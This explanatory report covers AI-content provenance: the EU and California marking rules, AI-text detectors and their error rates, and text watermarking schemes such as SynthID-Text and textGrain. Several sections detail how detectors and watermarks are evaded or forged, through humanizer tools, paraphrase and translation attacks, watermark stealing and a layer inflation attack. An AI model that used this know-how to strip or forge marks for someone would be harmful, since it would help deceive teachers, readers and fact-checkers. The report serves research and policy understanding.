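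A watermark helps only if someone checks for it and the checking tool works. *Google Gemini SynthID Detector Confuses Results Within Same Chat* (2026), from the fact-checking site Lead Stories, found that Gemini gave inconsistent answers about whether a video had a SynthID mark. When users uploaded another file in the same conversation, Gemini repeated its result for the first. The watermark itself may have been sound, but users got wrong answers about it. Google said by 16 July that it had fixed the fault.

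OpenAI now has a public checker that looks for C2PA metadata and SynthID marks from its own tools. OpenAI lists images, audio files and PDFs as supported formats, but not video. If the checker finds no signal, it does not report whether OpenAI's tools made the file, because the file could be genuine, come from another company's generator or have lost its marks. A public checker also lets attackers test whether they have defeated a watermark. Young and colleagues therefore recommend that companies add safeguards, such as using several watermarks, before releasing such a checker.

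### Article 50 and its timetable

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, broadly the companies that develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, to add machine-readable marks to synthetic images, video, audio and text. People must also be able to detect that the content is artificial. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) repeat the Act's requirement that the technical solutions be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", which the Act applies only as far as is technically feasible. The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input.

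Article 50(4) separately requires deployers to tell the audience when an image, video or recording is a deepfake, with special arrangements for art and satire. Deployers are people and organisations that use AI systems, except for personal, non-professional purposes. An advertising company that makes a deepfake of a celebrity may therefore have to label it even though the generator has already added a hidden mark.

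The Commission's guidelines are not binding. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code on 10 June 2026 that gives companies a practical way to comply. The code generally calls for providers to use several layers of marking, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate*. This fits the evidence that metadata and watermarks fail in different circumstances. Companies that break the law face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

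The duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, six days after the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force and amended the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that generators on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking requirement. Many of the generators that people already use are therefore still in their grace period. Content that was in circulation before 2 August can stay unmarked, although the Commission recommends marking it where feasible, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. A requirement for interoperable detection follows on 2 February 2027. PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID* reports that Google, which signed the code on 24 July, plans to meet this requirement through its SynthID partnerships.

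A deadline with fines attached gives companies a stronger reason to act than either pledge did. On 5 October 2026, OpenAI said it was extending its provenance work to text in the EU specifically to comply with the AI Act. It had adopted SynthID for images less than three months before the original deadline. The law may have contributed to that earlier decision, though OpenAI gave other reasons at the time.

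But the EU rules focus on attaching the signal, while the failures in the Sora tests came largely from platforms and products that did not keep, read or show it. The European Commission says platforms that only distribute other people's content are not deployers and are not liable under the Act. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks. According to Young and colleagues in January 2026, California's AI Transparency Act goes further.

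| Step | EU AI Act | California AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|
| Attach a hidden mark | Providers, from 2 August 2026; older systems by 2 December 2026 | Providers, from August 2026 |
| Keep it on platforms | Encouraged | Large platforms, from January 2027, where technically feasible |
| Tell viewers | Deployers must disclose deepfakes; no duty on platforms that only host them | Large platforms must display provenance data, from January 2027 |

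California's law also requires marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" to the extent technically feasible. Young and colleagues object that even the best hidden marks cannot meet this requirement against skilled attackers. They also criticise the display rule, which covers any provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard. Some older standards have no digital signature, so anyone can change the data, and a platform could display a forged date or origin as prominently as a signed record.

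## Detectors of AI-written text

When someone copies and pastes a paragraph, any metadata stays behind in the original file. A teacher who wants to know whether a machine wrote an essay therefore often has only the words to go on. Many teachers use post-hoc detectors for this. In a poll by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 43% of US teachers of grades 6 to 12 said they had used one in the 2024/25 school year, according to The Independent's *Who loses when AI detection tools fail?*

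### What the detectors measure

Some detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a text is. Chatbots build sentences by repeatedly picking a likely next word, so their writing tends to be more predictable than a person's. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of *N* words, where *p* is the probability that the model gave each word after reading the words before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p* over all the words)

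If the model gives every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Lower values mean more predictable text. Some detectors also measure "burstiness", or how much predictability varies across the text.

In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured perplexity with a small model from Meta. Human documents averaged 9.1 and ChatGPT's averaged 3.4, a difference detectors can use. But text from the basic version of MPT, an open model, averaged 14.0, so a detector that relied only on low perplexity would have misclassified much of it as human.

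Other detectors are classifiers. Like most deepfake detectors, they learn from labelled examples, in this case of human and AI writing. One is the commercial detector Pangram, whose developers also search for human texts that it wrongly flags and train it further on them.

AI-text detectors cannot prove their results. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) contrasts them with plagiarism checkers, which can show the passage that a student copied. A detector gives only a verdict and a score, so a student has no specific evidence to dispute.

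### OpenAI's classifier

OpenAI released a free classifier on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. The company hoped the tool would help counter automated misinformation campaigns, academic cheating and chatbots posing as people. According to *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the classifier correctly identified 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written texts in a "challenge set" of English texts.

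Suppose a school had run OpenAI's detector on 1,000 essays, 200 of them written by AI. At its published rates, the detector would have caught 52 of the AI essays and wrongly flagged 72 of the 800 human ones, so only 42% of its flags would have been right. The rates might have been better on ordinary essays than on OpenAI's challenge set, but OpenAI published no other figures.

OpenAI acknowledged these weaknesses at launch, warning that reliably detecting all AI-written text was impossible, that the tool was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, and that nobody should use it as the main basis for a decision. It was also unsure whether detection had a long-term advantage over evasion. Theorists have since derived a mathematical limit on how well any detector can do.

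On 20 July 2023 OpenAI withdrew its AI text classifier because of its "low rate of accuracy". The tool had lasted less than six months (Goodwin, *OpenAI's AI Text Classifier no longer available*). OpenAI said it was researching better ways to establish the origin of text, but its commitment in the same notice covered only audio and visual content. It had published error rates and withdrawn a tool that did not work well enough, which is more than many makers of detectors have done, but schools still had no reliable detector.

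### False flags on non-native writers

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 human-written practice essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese education forum. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones as AI-written. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one.

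Liang and colleagues suspected that the detectors were penalising a limited vocabulary, which makes a text more predictable. To test this, they had ChatGPT enrich the wording of the TOEFL essays. Although an AI had now edited the essays, the detectors flagged fewer of them as AI-written, and the average false positive rate fell to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%.

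The 61% figure is now mainly of historical interest. The samples were small, and the two groups differed in age and task as well as native language. Most of the detectors measured predictability with GPT-2, a 2019 model. But the editing experiment compared different versions of the same essays, so differences between the groups cannot explain its result.

Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, replied that its own assessment of the product had found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. *Style as a Confound* (2026) cautions that higher scores for non-native academic writing may also reflect the subject, the conventions of a discipline or a writer's habits.

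### The RAID benchmark

RAID, a dataset that Dugan, Hwang and colleagues released in May 2024 with funding from the US intelligence research agency IARPA, showed how much a detector's accuracy depends on the text. It contains more than six million texts from 11 language models, covering eight kinds of writing from news to recipes. The team tested 12 detectors and tried to set each one's cut-off so that it wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, but no cut-off brought ZeroGPT's false positive rate below 16.9%.

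Average true positive rates ranged from 35% to 85% on text that nobody had altered to evade detection. The commercial tool Originality.ai scored highest, followed by Binoculars, a free detector that uses perplexity. Rates also varied widely between generators. GPTZero, another commercial tool, caught 99% of ChatGPT's texts but only 25% of those from the basic version of MPT. A generation setting that discourages repetition lowered accuracy by up to 38 points, and people can use it without meaning to evade detection.

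Edits meant to evade detection had very different effects depending on the tool. One character-level change cut Originality.ai's true positive rate from 85% to 9% but hardly affected GPTZero. Paraphrasing raised Originality.ai's rate to 97%. An evader who doesn't know which detector a reader uses could therefore make detection easier by accident. Dugan and colleagues still opposed any use of detectors to discipline people.

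In a follow-up contest, several entrants caught more than 99% of RAID's AI texts at the same 5% false positive rate (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*). The entrants could train on every model and kind of writing in the test, so the results show that one detector can cover many generators, but not that it can detect text from a generator it wasn't trained on.

Binoculars has since performed poorly on text from newer models. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, tested it and a similar free tool on US government texts that 2026 models had rewritten in a stereotypically AI-like style. Both tools had AUCs below 0.4, meaning they usually rated the human texts as more machine-like than the AI versions. The artificial style makes this an unusual test, but stereotypical AI prose ought to be easy to detect.

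### Commercial detectors in 2025 and 2026

The best commercial tools have improved greatly. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three of them, along with the free detector OpenAI built for GPT-2. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and had four recent models write matching passages. The table shows the results with every cut-off set to the middle of the scale. The ranges cover the four models.

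| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

Originality.ai did much better with a separate cut-off for each kind of writing, missing at most 4.5% in any category, but Jabarian and Imas had chosen those cut-offs using the test passages themselves. The University of Chicago, where both work, and a Google research programme funded the study. The two researchers declared no conflicts of interest. The study's main weakness is its choice of human texts. Half were excerpts from novels published before 2000, and none were student essays, which are probably harder than those novels to tell from a chatbot's prose.

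Tests by other groups support the low error rates. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by bloggers, short-story writers and scientists, all from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. Each detector missed at most 1% of the texts that three leading models wrote from short, plain instructions. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of AI-written pages among the sources that AI search engines cite, found that Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts or on new text from three recent models. However, the human texts came from RAID, which has been public since 2024, so the companies may have trained on them.

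A detector that makes no mistakes on *n* independent texts could still plausibly have a true error rate as high as 3/*n*. For the 1,992 passages, that is about 0.15%, or 150 false flags a year at a university that checks 100,000 human-written papers annually. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* claims a rate of 0.004% on academic essays, which would mean four false flags. None of these independent tests was large enough to check that claim. They also gave no separate results for non-native writers, so they cannot show whether the problem Liang and colleagues found persists.

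Detectors can still wrongly flag short passages. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) says a reader accused him of using AI after Pangram classified a 300-word section of one of his essays as entirely AI-written, with high confidence. When he submitted the full 5,000-word essay, including that section, Pangram classified it as entirely human. He says he used no AI. This is one writer's account, but an accuser can search a writer's whole archive for a section that a detector flags. If a detector wrongly flags one section in 500, a prolific writer will probably have written a few such sections.

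Results for the best detectors are also a poor guide to the rest of the market. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, ran five detectors on ten of its own articles from 2020 to 2022. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that Pangram gave all ten an AI score of 0%, while Sidekicker gave every article at least 71%.

### Text with some help from AI

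Many writers use AI to polish their drafts, and detectors don't distinguish this well from having AI write the whole text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts. Pangram gave the team access to its software. Neither tool flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After the team had Google's Gemini improve the prose of each abstract, Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%.

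Karr and colleagues treat the improved abstracts as a stand-in for help that a university might allow, and conclude that detectors punish honest students. But they went beyond grammar correction by asking Gemini to make at least some changes and to make the prose sound more human. A flag on such a text is arguably correct, because a machine chose some of the words, but the university still can't tell from it whose ideas the text contains.

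Jabarian and Imas suggest that schools could use a stricter cut-off to avoid flagging text written with light AI assistance. But when Karr and colleagues raised Pangram's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6, it still flagged 80% of the improved recent abstracts.

In the same study, Pangram flagged 15% of the original abstracts from 2023 to 2025, including 27% of those in theology but only 2% in chemistry. The paper presents this gap as a sign that detectors treat disciplines unevenly. But Pangram had flagged none of the older theology abstracts, so AI use by recent authors seems a more likely explanation than a bias against theological prose.

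### What rewriting tools do to the results

Someone trying to avoid detection can ask a model to imitate a particular writer or pay for a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites AI text to get past detectors. The next table applies Pangram's measured miss rates to the 200 AI essays in the earlier example.

| AI text | Essays caught (of 200) | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 200 | Epoch AI |
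| Imitation of a known author | 180 | Epoch AI |
| Rewritten with StealthGPT | At least 190 | Jabarian and Imas |
| Rewritten with Undetectable AI | 3 to 7 | Karr and colleagues |

The tests used different texts and different versions of Pangram, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the two rewriting tools is far too large to dismiss. GPTZero missed 26% to 77% of the passages StealthGPT rewrote, depending on the generator and kind of writing, and about 96% of the abstracts Undetectable AI rewrote. Imitation worked best in scientific writing, where Pangram missed 25% of the passages.

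Undetectable AI does not always evade detectors. Wang and colleagues analysed 11 commercial humanizers using scores from a public leaderboard for October 2026, in which seven commercial detectors had rated each rewritten text from 0 (AI) to 1 (human). Undetectable AI averaged only 0.13, so the detectors mostly recognised its output. Nine of the 11 tools averaged 0.60 or more, and the highest average was 0.96. The different results for Undetectable AI may come from updates, settings or the kind of text, but nobody has tested which. Whatever the cause, a school doesn't know which tool a student used or how well its detector currently performs against that tool.

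Rewriting text to evade detection can introduce errors. Wang and colleagues checked whether rewriting tools preserved numbers, names and quotations. Depending on the tool, at least one was changed or dropped in 35% to 65% of the texts that contained any. Most changes were to words in quotation marks, many of which were not real quotations. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%. A spammer may not care about such errors, and a careful student can correct them by comparing the two versions.

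Newer detectors may catch more of the AI-written text that older ones miss. Wang and colleagues asked Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between options, whether a human or an AI had written each text. With the false positive rate fixed at 5%, Jev caught 57% of texts that an open-source humanizer had rewritten, while four older free detectors caught between 5% and 20%. Jev still missed 43%, and the team set the cut-off on the same texts it used for the test.

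OpenAI's classifier failed, and better detectors arrived late. By the spring of 2024, detectors could recognise most plain ChatGPT text if users accepted a 5% false positive rate. The first of these studies to show false positive rates low enough for serious use came out in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, and it covers only the best tools. These tools now work well against people who paste in a chatbot's answer unchanged, so they are useful for catching careless cheating or estimating how much of the web AI has written. They are unreliable against anyone willing to pay for a rewriting tool. In 2023, OpenAI listed countering automated misinformation campaigns as the first use for its classifier, but the organisers of such campaigns have both the money and the motive to use rewriting tools.

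## Watermarks in AI-written text

Post-hoc detectors rely on a text's style, but a developer can also watermark text as its model generates it. The watermark is in the choice of words, so unlike metadata it survives copying and pasting. Researchers had workable methods by early 2023, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not announce text watermarks for their chatbots until the second half of 2026.

### The green-list method

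A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. In 2023 Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a method that uses a secret key and the preceding text to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. The split changes from one token to the next, so readers don't notice the text favouring particular words.

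Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens, without knowing the prompt. If *G* is the number of green tokens, *T* the total number of tokens and γ the share of green tokens expected by chance, the test score is:

z = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

Suppose a watermark's green list contains half of the vocabulary at each step, and a 200-token passage contains 130 green tokens. A person who doesn't know the lists would use about 100. The passage's z-score is 4.2, which fewer than one unmarked passage in 50,000 would reach by chance. If someone rewrites the passage and only 112 green tokens remain, the z-score falls to 1.7. About one unmarked passage in 20 would score that high, so the result is weak evidence. Short texts are also difficult to identify, because a 40-token text with the original 65% share of green tokens has a z-score of only 1.9.

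Unlike post-hoc detectors, this test has a false positive rate that a checker can calculate in advance, because human writers don't know the key. This works as long as the count leaves out repeated phrases. The rate doesn't depend on how simply somebody writes, so a watermark avoids the bias against non-native writers that Liang and colleagues found.

Predictable text is also hard to watermark, because the software needs a choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that names Isaac Newton's most famous work. After "Principia", the only right word is "Mathematica", so the software cannot mark that word. Mathematics and most code have the same limitation, although comments and variable names leave some freedom.

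### Aaronson's method and tournament sampling

The green-list method changes how often a model uses certain words. In autumn 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had devised a method at OpenAI that leaves the model's probabilities alone and replaces only the random draw used to pick each token. For each candidate token, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a random-looking number *r* between 0 and 1. It then picks the token with the highest value of *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives that token.

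Suppose a model is describing cold weather and gives "overcast" a probability of 0.7 and "grey" 0.3. If *r* is 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.9 for "grey", the two values are 0.37 and 0.70, and the software picks "grey". Across many sentences it picks "overcast" 70% of the time, as it would without the watermark.

A detector recomputes *r* for every token in the text. In unmarked text, the average is 0.5. In marked text, the average for tokens of probability *p* is 1/(1 + *p*), so less likely tokens provide more evidence of a watermark. The average is 0.77 for a token with a 30% chance and 0.5 for a token that was certain, which therefore provides no evidence.

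Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which the company described in *Nature* in 2024, chooses each word through a tournament. The software draws several candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word can enter more than once. It uses a key to give each candidate a 0 or 1 for every round, and a 1 beats a 0. The winner goes into the text. A detector then averages the values of all the words across all the rounds. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, and marked text should score higher.

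### OpenAI's unreleased tool

In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, Weights & Biases' *OpenAI To Watermark GPT Models, Mitigating Potential Misuse* reported that OpenAI was developing a watermark based on a secret random-looking function. Aaronson's colleague Hendrik Kirchner built and tested it. But according to Aaronson in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, OpenAI's leaders decided against using it, mostly because they feared that customers would leave for a rival that didn't watermark.

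The Wall Street Journal reported on the unused tool in August 2024, and OpenAI then confirmed its existence. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024), OpenAI said the tool worked well on paraphrased text but not on translated text or text rewritten by another model, so it considered the tool trivial to evade. In an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI added that it had prioritised audio and visual content because many people considered the risks there to be higher.

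OpenAI also worried that a watermark could "stigmatize use of AI as a useful writing tool for non-native English speakers", as quoted in BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool*. Unlike the false flags that Liang and colleagues studied, the detector would be right that these writers had used AI. The harm would come from other people treating any use of AI as cheating.

OpenAI also had evidence for its commercial worry. In a worldwide survey it commissioned, people supported a detection tool by four to one, but in another survey nearly a third of ChatGPT users said such a tool would put them off (van der Watt, in *OpenAI hesitant to release accurate ChatGPT text detector*). People may not do what they say in a survey, but OpenAI alone would have lost any customers who left, while teachers and readers would have got most of the benefit.

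### How well the marks survive editing

Google put its SynthID-Text watermark into Gemini and tested its effect on quality across nearly 20 million live responses, according to Tech Trenches' *Claude Watermark*. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference between watermarked and unwatermarked text. In a separate controlled study, people who compared the answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

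Other researchers have since tested how editing affects the watermark. In *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) used 200 marked and 200 unmarked texts, each 200 tokens long.

| Change to the marked text | AUC | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |
| Up to 70% of words replaced with synonyms | Above 0.94 | 82% | 3.5% |
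| Light paraphrase | 0.91 | 90% | 23% |
| Ten times as much human text added | 0.62 | 99.5% | 53% |

The true positive rates overstate how well detection works, because Han and colleagues chose a new cut-off for each row after seeing the results, to best balance missed marks and false flags. No school could accept a false positive rate of 23%, and a stricter cut-off would catch fewer of the paraphrased texts. Han and colleagues also translated texts into another language and back. Translation through Chinese damaged the mark most and through Japanese least, so a test that uses only one language could be misleading. Their own hybrid method, which ties part of the mark to the meaning of the text, improved a combined measure of detection by about 11% on average.

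Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Vaporizer*, tested SynthID-Text and two other methods on text generated from 100 prompts. With one of the other two, a green-list method, marked text had an average z-score of 8.4 and unmarked text −0.5. After translation into French, German or Spanish and back, the marked text still averaged at least 6.0, so most of the marks would still be detectable. The most effective paraphrasing model reduced the average to 0.9, and no paraphrased text scored above 3.5, so a detector with a cut-off of 4 would have missed them all.

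Ng and colleagues nevertheless report that this paraphrasing removed the mark from only 23% of the texts, because they counted a removal only when z fell below zero. Using a similarly strict test for SynthID-Text, they found that paraphrasing removed the mark from 14% of texts and translation from 2% to 3%. That test would count about half of all unmarked texts as still marked. The low removal rates are therefore no reason to think that a practical SynthID-Text detector would catch the other 86% of paraphrased texts.

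Omidi, Dong and Wang prove in *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack* that SynthID-Text's simple average score becomes unreliable as the number of tournament rounds grows, and they describe an attack that doesn't require access to the model's internals. Aaronson is more hopeful about watermarks that work on a text's concepts instead of its individual words, which might survive paraphrasing. But these have no theoretical guarantees, and a proof suggests that no text watermark can be foolproof.

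### Forged marks

An attacker may want to add a mark instead of removing one, for instance to make a journalist's own article look machine-written. Lucent Innovation's *How LLM Tools Watermark Generated Text* summarises a 2024 study, *Watermark Stealing*, which inferred green-list rules by querying a marked model. This cost less than $50 and made it possible to forge or remove marks, each with a success rate above 80%. The result concerns green-list methods, so it doesn't show how easily someone could forge SynthID-Text. It does make the z score less reliable, because the calculated false positive rate covers only chance matches, not deliberate ones.

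Cryptographers have proposed a way to prevent forgery. The developer encodes a digital signature in the choice of words, and anyone can check it without a secret key. But Ng and colleagues explain that the signature depends on the exact tokens, so even small edits can break it. The methods that better survive editing rely on a secret key, which is one reason their owners are reluctant to let everyone run the detector.

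A genuine mark can mislead people much as a forged one can. If a journalist writes an article in Polish and has Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, translate it into English, the translation is marked throughout because Claude chose every English word, even though the reporting and argument are the journalist's.

### What the developers mark in 2026

The AI Act's marking requirement also covers text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* states that all Claude models launched since 2 August 2026 mark their text, including on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. In early September those models were Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text and is adding marks to its older models. Users cannot turn the watermark off, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

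OpenAI followed on 5 October with its own method, textGrain. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* reports that the company planned to introduce it within weeks for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but only in the EU. Software developers elsewhere can switch it on for some models.

| Developer | Text marked | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini, including text generated through its API | No public tool |
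| Anthropic | Models launched since 2 August 2026, worldwide | Eligible organisations, such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and schools |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; optional for API customers | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Even companies that build on these models can struggle to find out whether their text is marked. In a Google developer forum thread, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, the maker of a small European game asked because the law also applies to the game. The first person to reply said that Gemini's API did not mark text, then posted a correction in August 2026 after checking with the Gemini team. A later reply confirmed that customers had no public tool for checking this themselves.

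Aaronson took Anthropic's August announcement to mean that anyone would be able to run its detector. In late November most people still couldn't, according to *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026). OpenAI also restricts access to its detector, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. These restrictions leave most teachers still unable to check for the watermarks. Aaronson says academics have begged him for a way to check students' work, and he mainly sends them to Pangram, which doesn't use watermarks.

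OpenAI published detection rates for textGrain at a target false positive rate of 1%. On subjects such as psychology, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages, but it did much worse on mathematics. In a separate test with 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut the detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. Han and colleagues found SynthID-Text much more resistant to synonyms, but they used a small, older model, whose less predictable text may have been easier to watermark.

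In the earlier example of 1,000 essays, 200 of them written by AI, OpenAI's 2023 classifier would have caught 52 and wrongly flagged 72. If all 200 were unedited 400-token texts from ChatGPT with the new watermark, the detector would catch about 190 and wrongly flag eight. If the students replaced a quarter of the words with synonyms and the false positive rate stayed at 1%, it would catch 34. It would catch essays from Claude or Gemini only by chance, because each company uses its own key.

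Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, compared textGrain mathematically with Aaronson's method. They modelled a text of *n* tokens in which a share of about *n*^(−*p*) keeps its mark after editing, and the chance that the next token is not the language model's most likely choice is about *n*^(−*q*). As texts get longer, a good detector can find Aaronson's mark if *p* + *q*/2 is below 1/2. For the basic version of textGrain, *p* + *q* must be below 1/2, so *q*, which is higher when wording is more predictable, has twice the weight.

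In exchange, textGrain keeps some ordinary randomness, while Aaronson's method tends to give the same answer to a repeated prompt. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee built a simple alternative that keeps this randomness and can be detected in a case where textGrain can't, so OpenAI may be able to improve its method. Their result concerns very long texts and doesn't give a detection rate for an essay, so it is compatible with OpenAI's finding that textGrain did at least as well as the other methods in its tests, including SynthID-Text.

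### Objections to Claude's watermark

Some users objected that a watermark must make the writing worse. The technology blogger John Gruber doubted that anyone could hide a signal in the choice of words without affecting the meaning. Aaronson replied that a chatbot's answer is already a random pick from a huge number of about equally good ones, so readers couldn't notice a different source of randomness. Gruber's objection is stronger against the green-list method, which changes the model's probabilities. Tom's Guide's *Claude is watermarking every response* quotes Alexander Cui, head of research at the detection company GPTZero, saying that quality does "subtly decrease". But GPTZero sells a competing way to detect AI text, and the Gemini trial is stronger evidence than Cui's general remark.

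The uncertainty about what a mark means is harder to resolve. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that a press officer who uses Claude only to tidy or translate a press release could end up with a marked document. Anthropic says light proofreading may change too few words for the mark to register, but that a detector cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Karr and colleagues found the same problem when they tested post-hoc detectors on AI-polished abstracts.

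Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) that people hostile to any use of AI will treat a mark as proof of cheating. He expects this to hurt mostly people who use the tools responsibly, since those with something to hide can remove the mark. Restricting access to the detector limits such accusations for now, but it also keeps accused writers from checking the evidence.

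Masnick also thinks Anthropic went further than the law requires by marking text worldwide. Anthropic says it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, initially wondered why the company couldn't mark only EU users' text, and a reader replied that the law can also cover text generated outside the EU but used inside it. OpenAI's narrower launch suggests a company can limit marking by the user's location, though some unmarked text will certainly reach European readers.

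### Why text watermarks took so long

Technical limits explain little of the delay. OpenAI had a working version within months of Aaronson's proposal, and Google used a related method in Gemini by 2024. The weaknesses OpenAI cited in 2024 were real, but the company decided to launch its 2026 watermark even though it still loses most of its signal when someone replaces a quarter of the words. The methods improved in the meantime but did not solve the problem OpenAI had given as a reason to wait.

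Commercial incentives fit the timing better. If only one company watermarked its text, it risked losing customers to competitors that didn't, as OpenAI's leaders feared. Google watermarked Gemini's text despite this risk, but it let so few people check for the mark that users had little reason to worry about it.

A legal duty to watermark text reduces the disadvantage of doing so because it applies to competitors too. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have all signed the part of the EU's voluntary code that covers marking and detection, according to Search Engine Journal. Anthropic and OpenAI both give the AI Act as their reason for marking text, and OpenAI does so by default only where the Act applies. Aaronson had hoped that California would require text watermarks earlier, but its law covers only audio and visual content. The 2023 White House pledge also left out text.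 OpenAI and Anthropic therefore seem to have waited mainly because no law required them to mark text, and commercial incentives explain why they needed one.

The law cannot guarantee watermarks in text from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Whoever runs such a model also controls the software that picks each token, and can leave the watermark out. Google has released an open-source version of SynthID-Text for people who run their own models, but they have to choose to use it. An unmarked model can also rewrite text from a marked one. Cui says that Claude's watermark generally doesn't survive this. Raschka agrees that rewriting would remove the mark, but warns that changing so many words could make the text worse.

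## Automated moderation of hate speech on social platforms

Detectors and watermarks help people judge whether a machine made something, but social platforms also have to judge whether a post breaks their rules, whoever wrote it. They receive too many posts for people to read them all, so their executives have long hoped that software would take over the work. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the US Congress he was optimistic that within five to ten years AI tools would understand some of the linguistic nuances needed to flag hate speech more accurately.

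### Zuckerberg's forecast

On 10 April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), testified before two Senate committees. Facebook then relied mostly on users to report hate speech and staff to delete it. Zuckerberg was optimistic that within five to ten years the company would have "AI tools that can get into some of the linguistic nuances" and flag posts more accurately, according to Quartz. He admitted that the existing tools weren't ready and that the error rate was higher than he liked. Facebook planned to increase its security and content-review staff from about 15,000 to 20,000 by the end of the year, according to Scientific American's *Can AI Really Solve Facebook's Problems?* (2018).

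The ten-year forecast is not due until April 2028, and it sets no measure of success. Tools that grasp "some" nuances and are more accurate than those of 2018 would satisfy its wording, even if they only passed posts to human reviewers. Listeners could easily have understood it as more ambitious. The Washington Post, in an article carried by the South China Morning Post, counted about 23 references to AI in the five-hour hearing, where Zuckerberg also offered it as an answer to fake news, discriminatory adverts and terrorist propaganda.

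Many of the doubts at the time concerned language. EFF, a digital-rights group, argued that software could not yet handle sarcasm, irony or regional slang. It cited a Google comment-rating tool that had originally estimated an 85% chance that readers would find "I am a black woman" toxic. Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University told Scientific American that AI lacked the common sense needed to understand what people mean. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was more hopeful. He thought that AI combined with user reports, weighted by each reporter's reliability, could remove enough abuse to make posting it futile. But he couldn't tell whether Facebook would achieve this, because it had not published its methods or results.

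Douek (2018) argued in *Zuckerberg's New Hate Speech Plan* that better software would not settle what counts as hate speech, because that is a value judgement whether a reviewer makes it post by post or an engineer builds it into a program. When a senator asked Zuckerberg to define the term, he called it a really hard question. Douek also worried that automatic removal would hide these judgements, since few people would see the deleted posts and be able to object.

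Pomerleau's objection is much weaker now, because today's language models follow context far better than the software of 2018. Douek's objection still applies to every figure below, because a platform measures hate speech by its own definition and can change that definition.

### What the published rates measure

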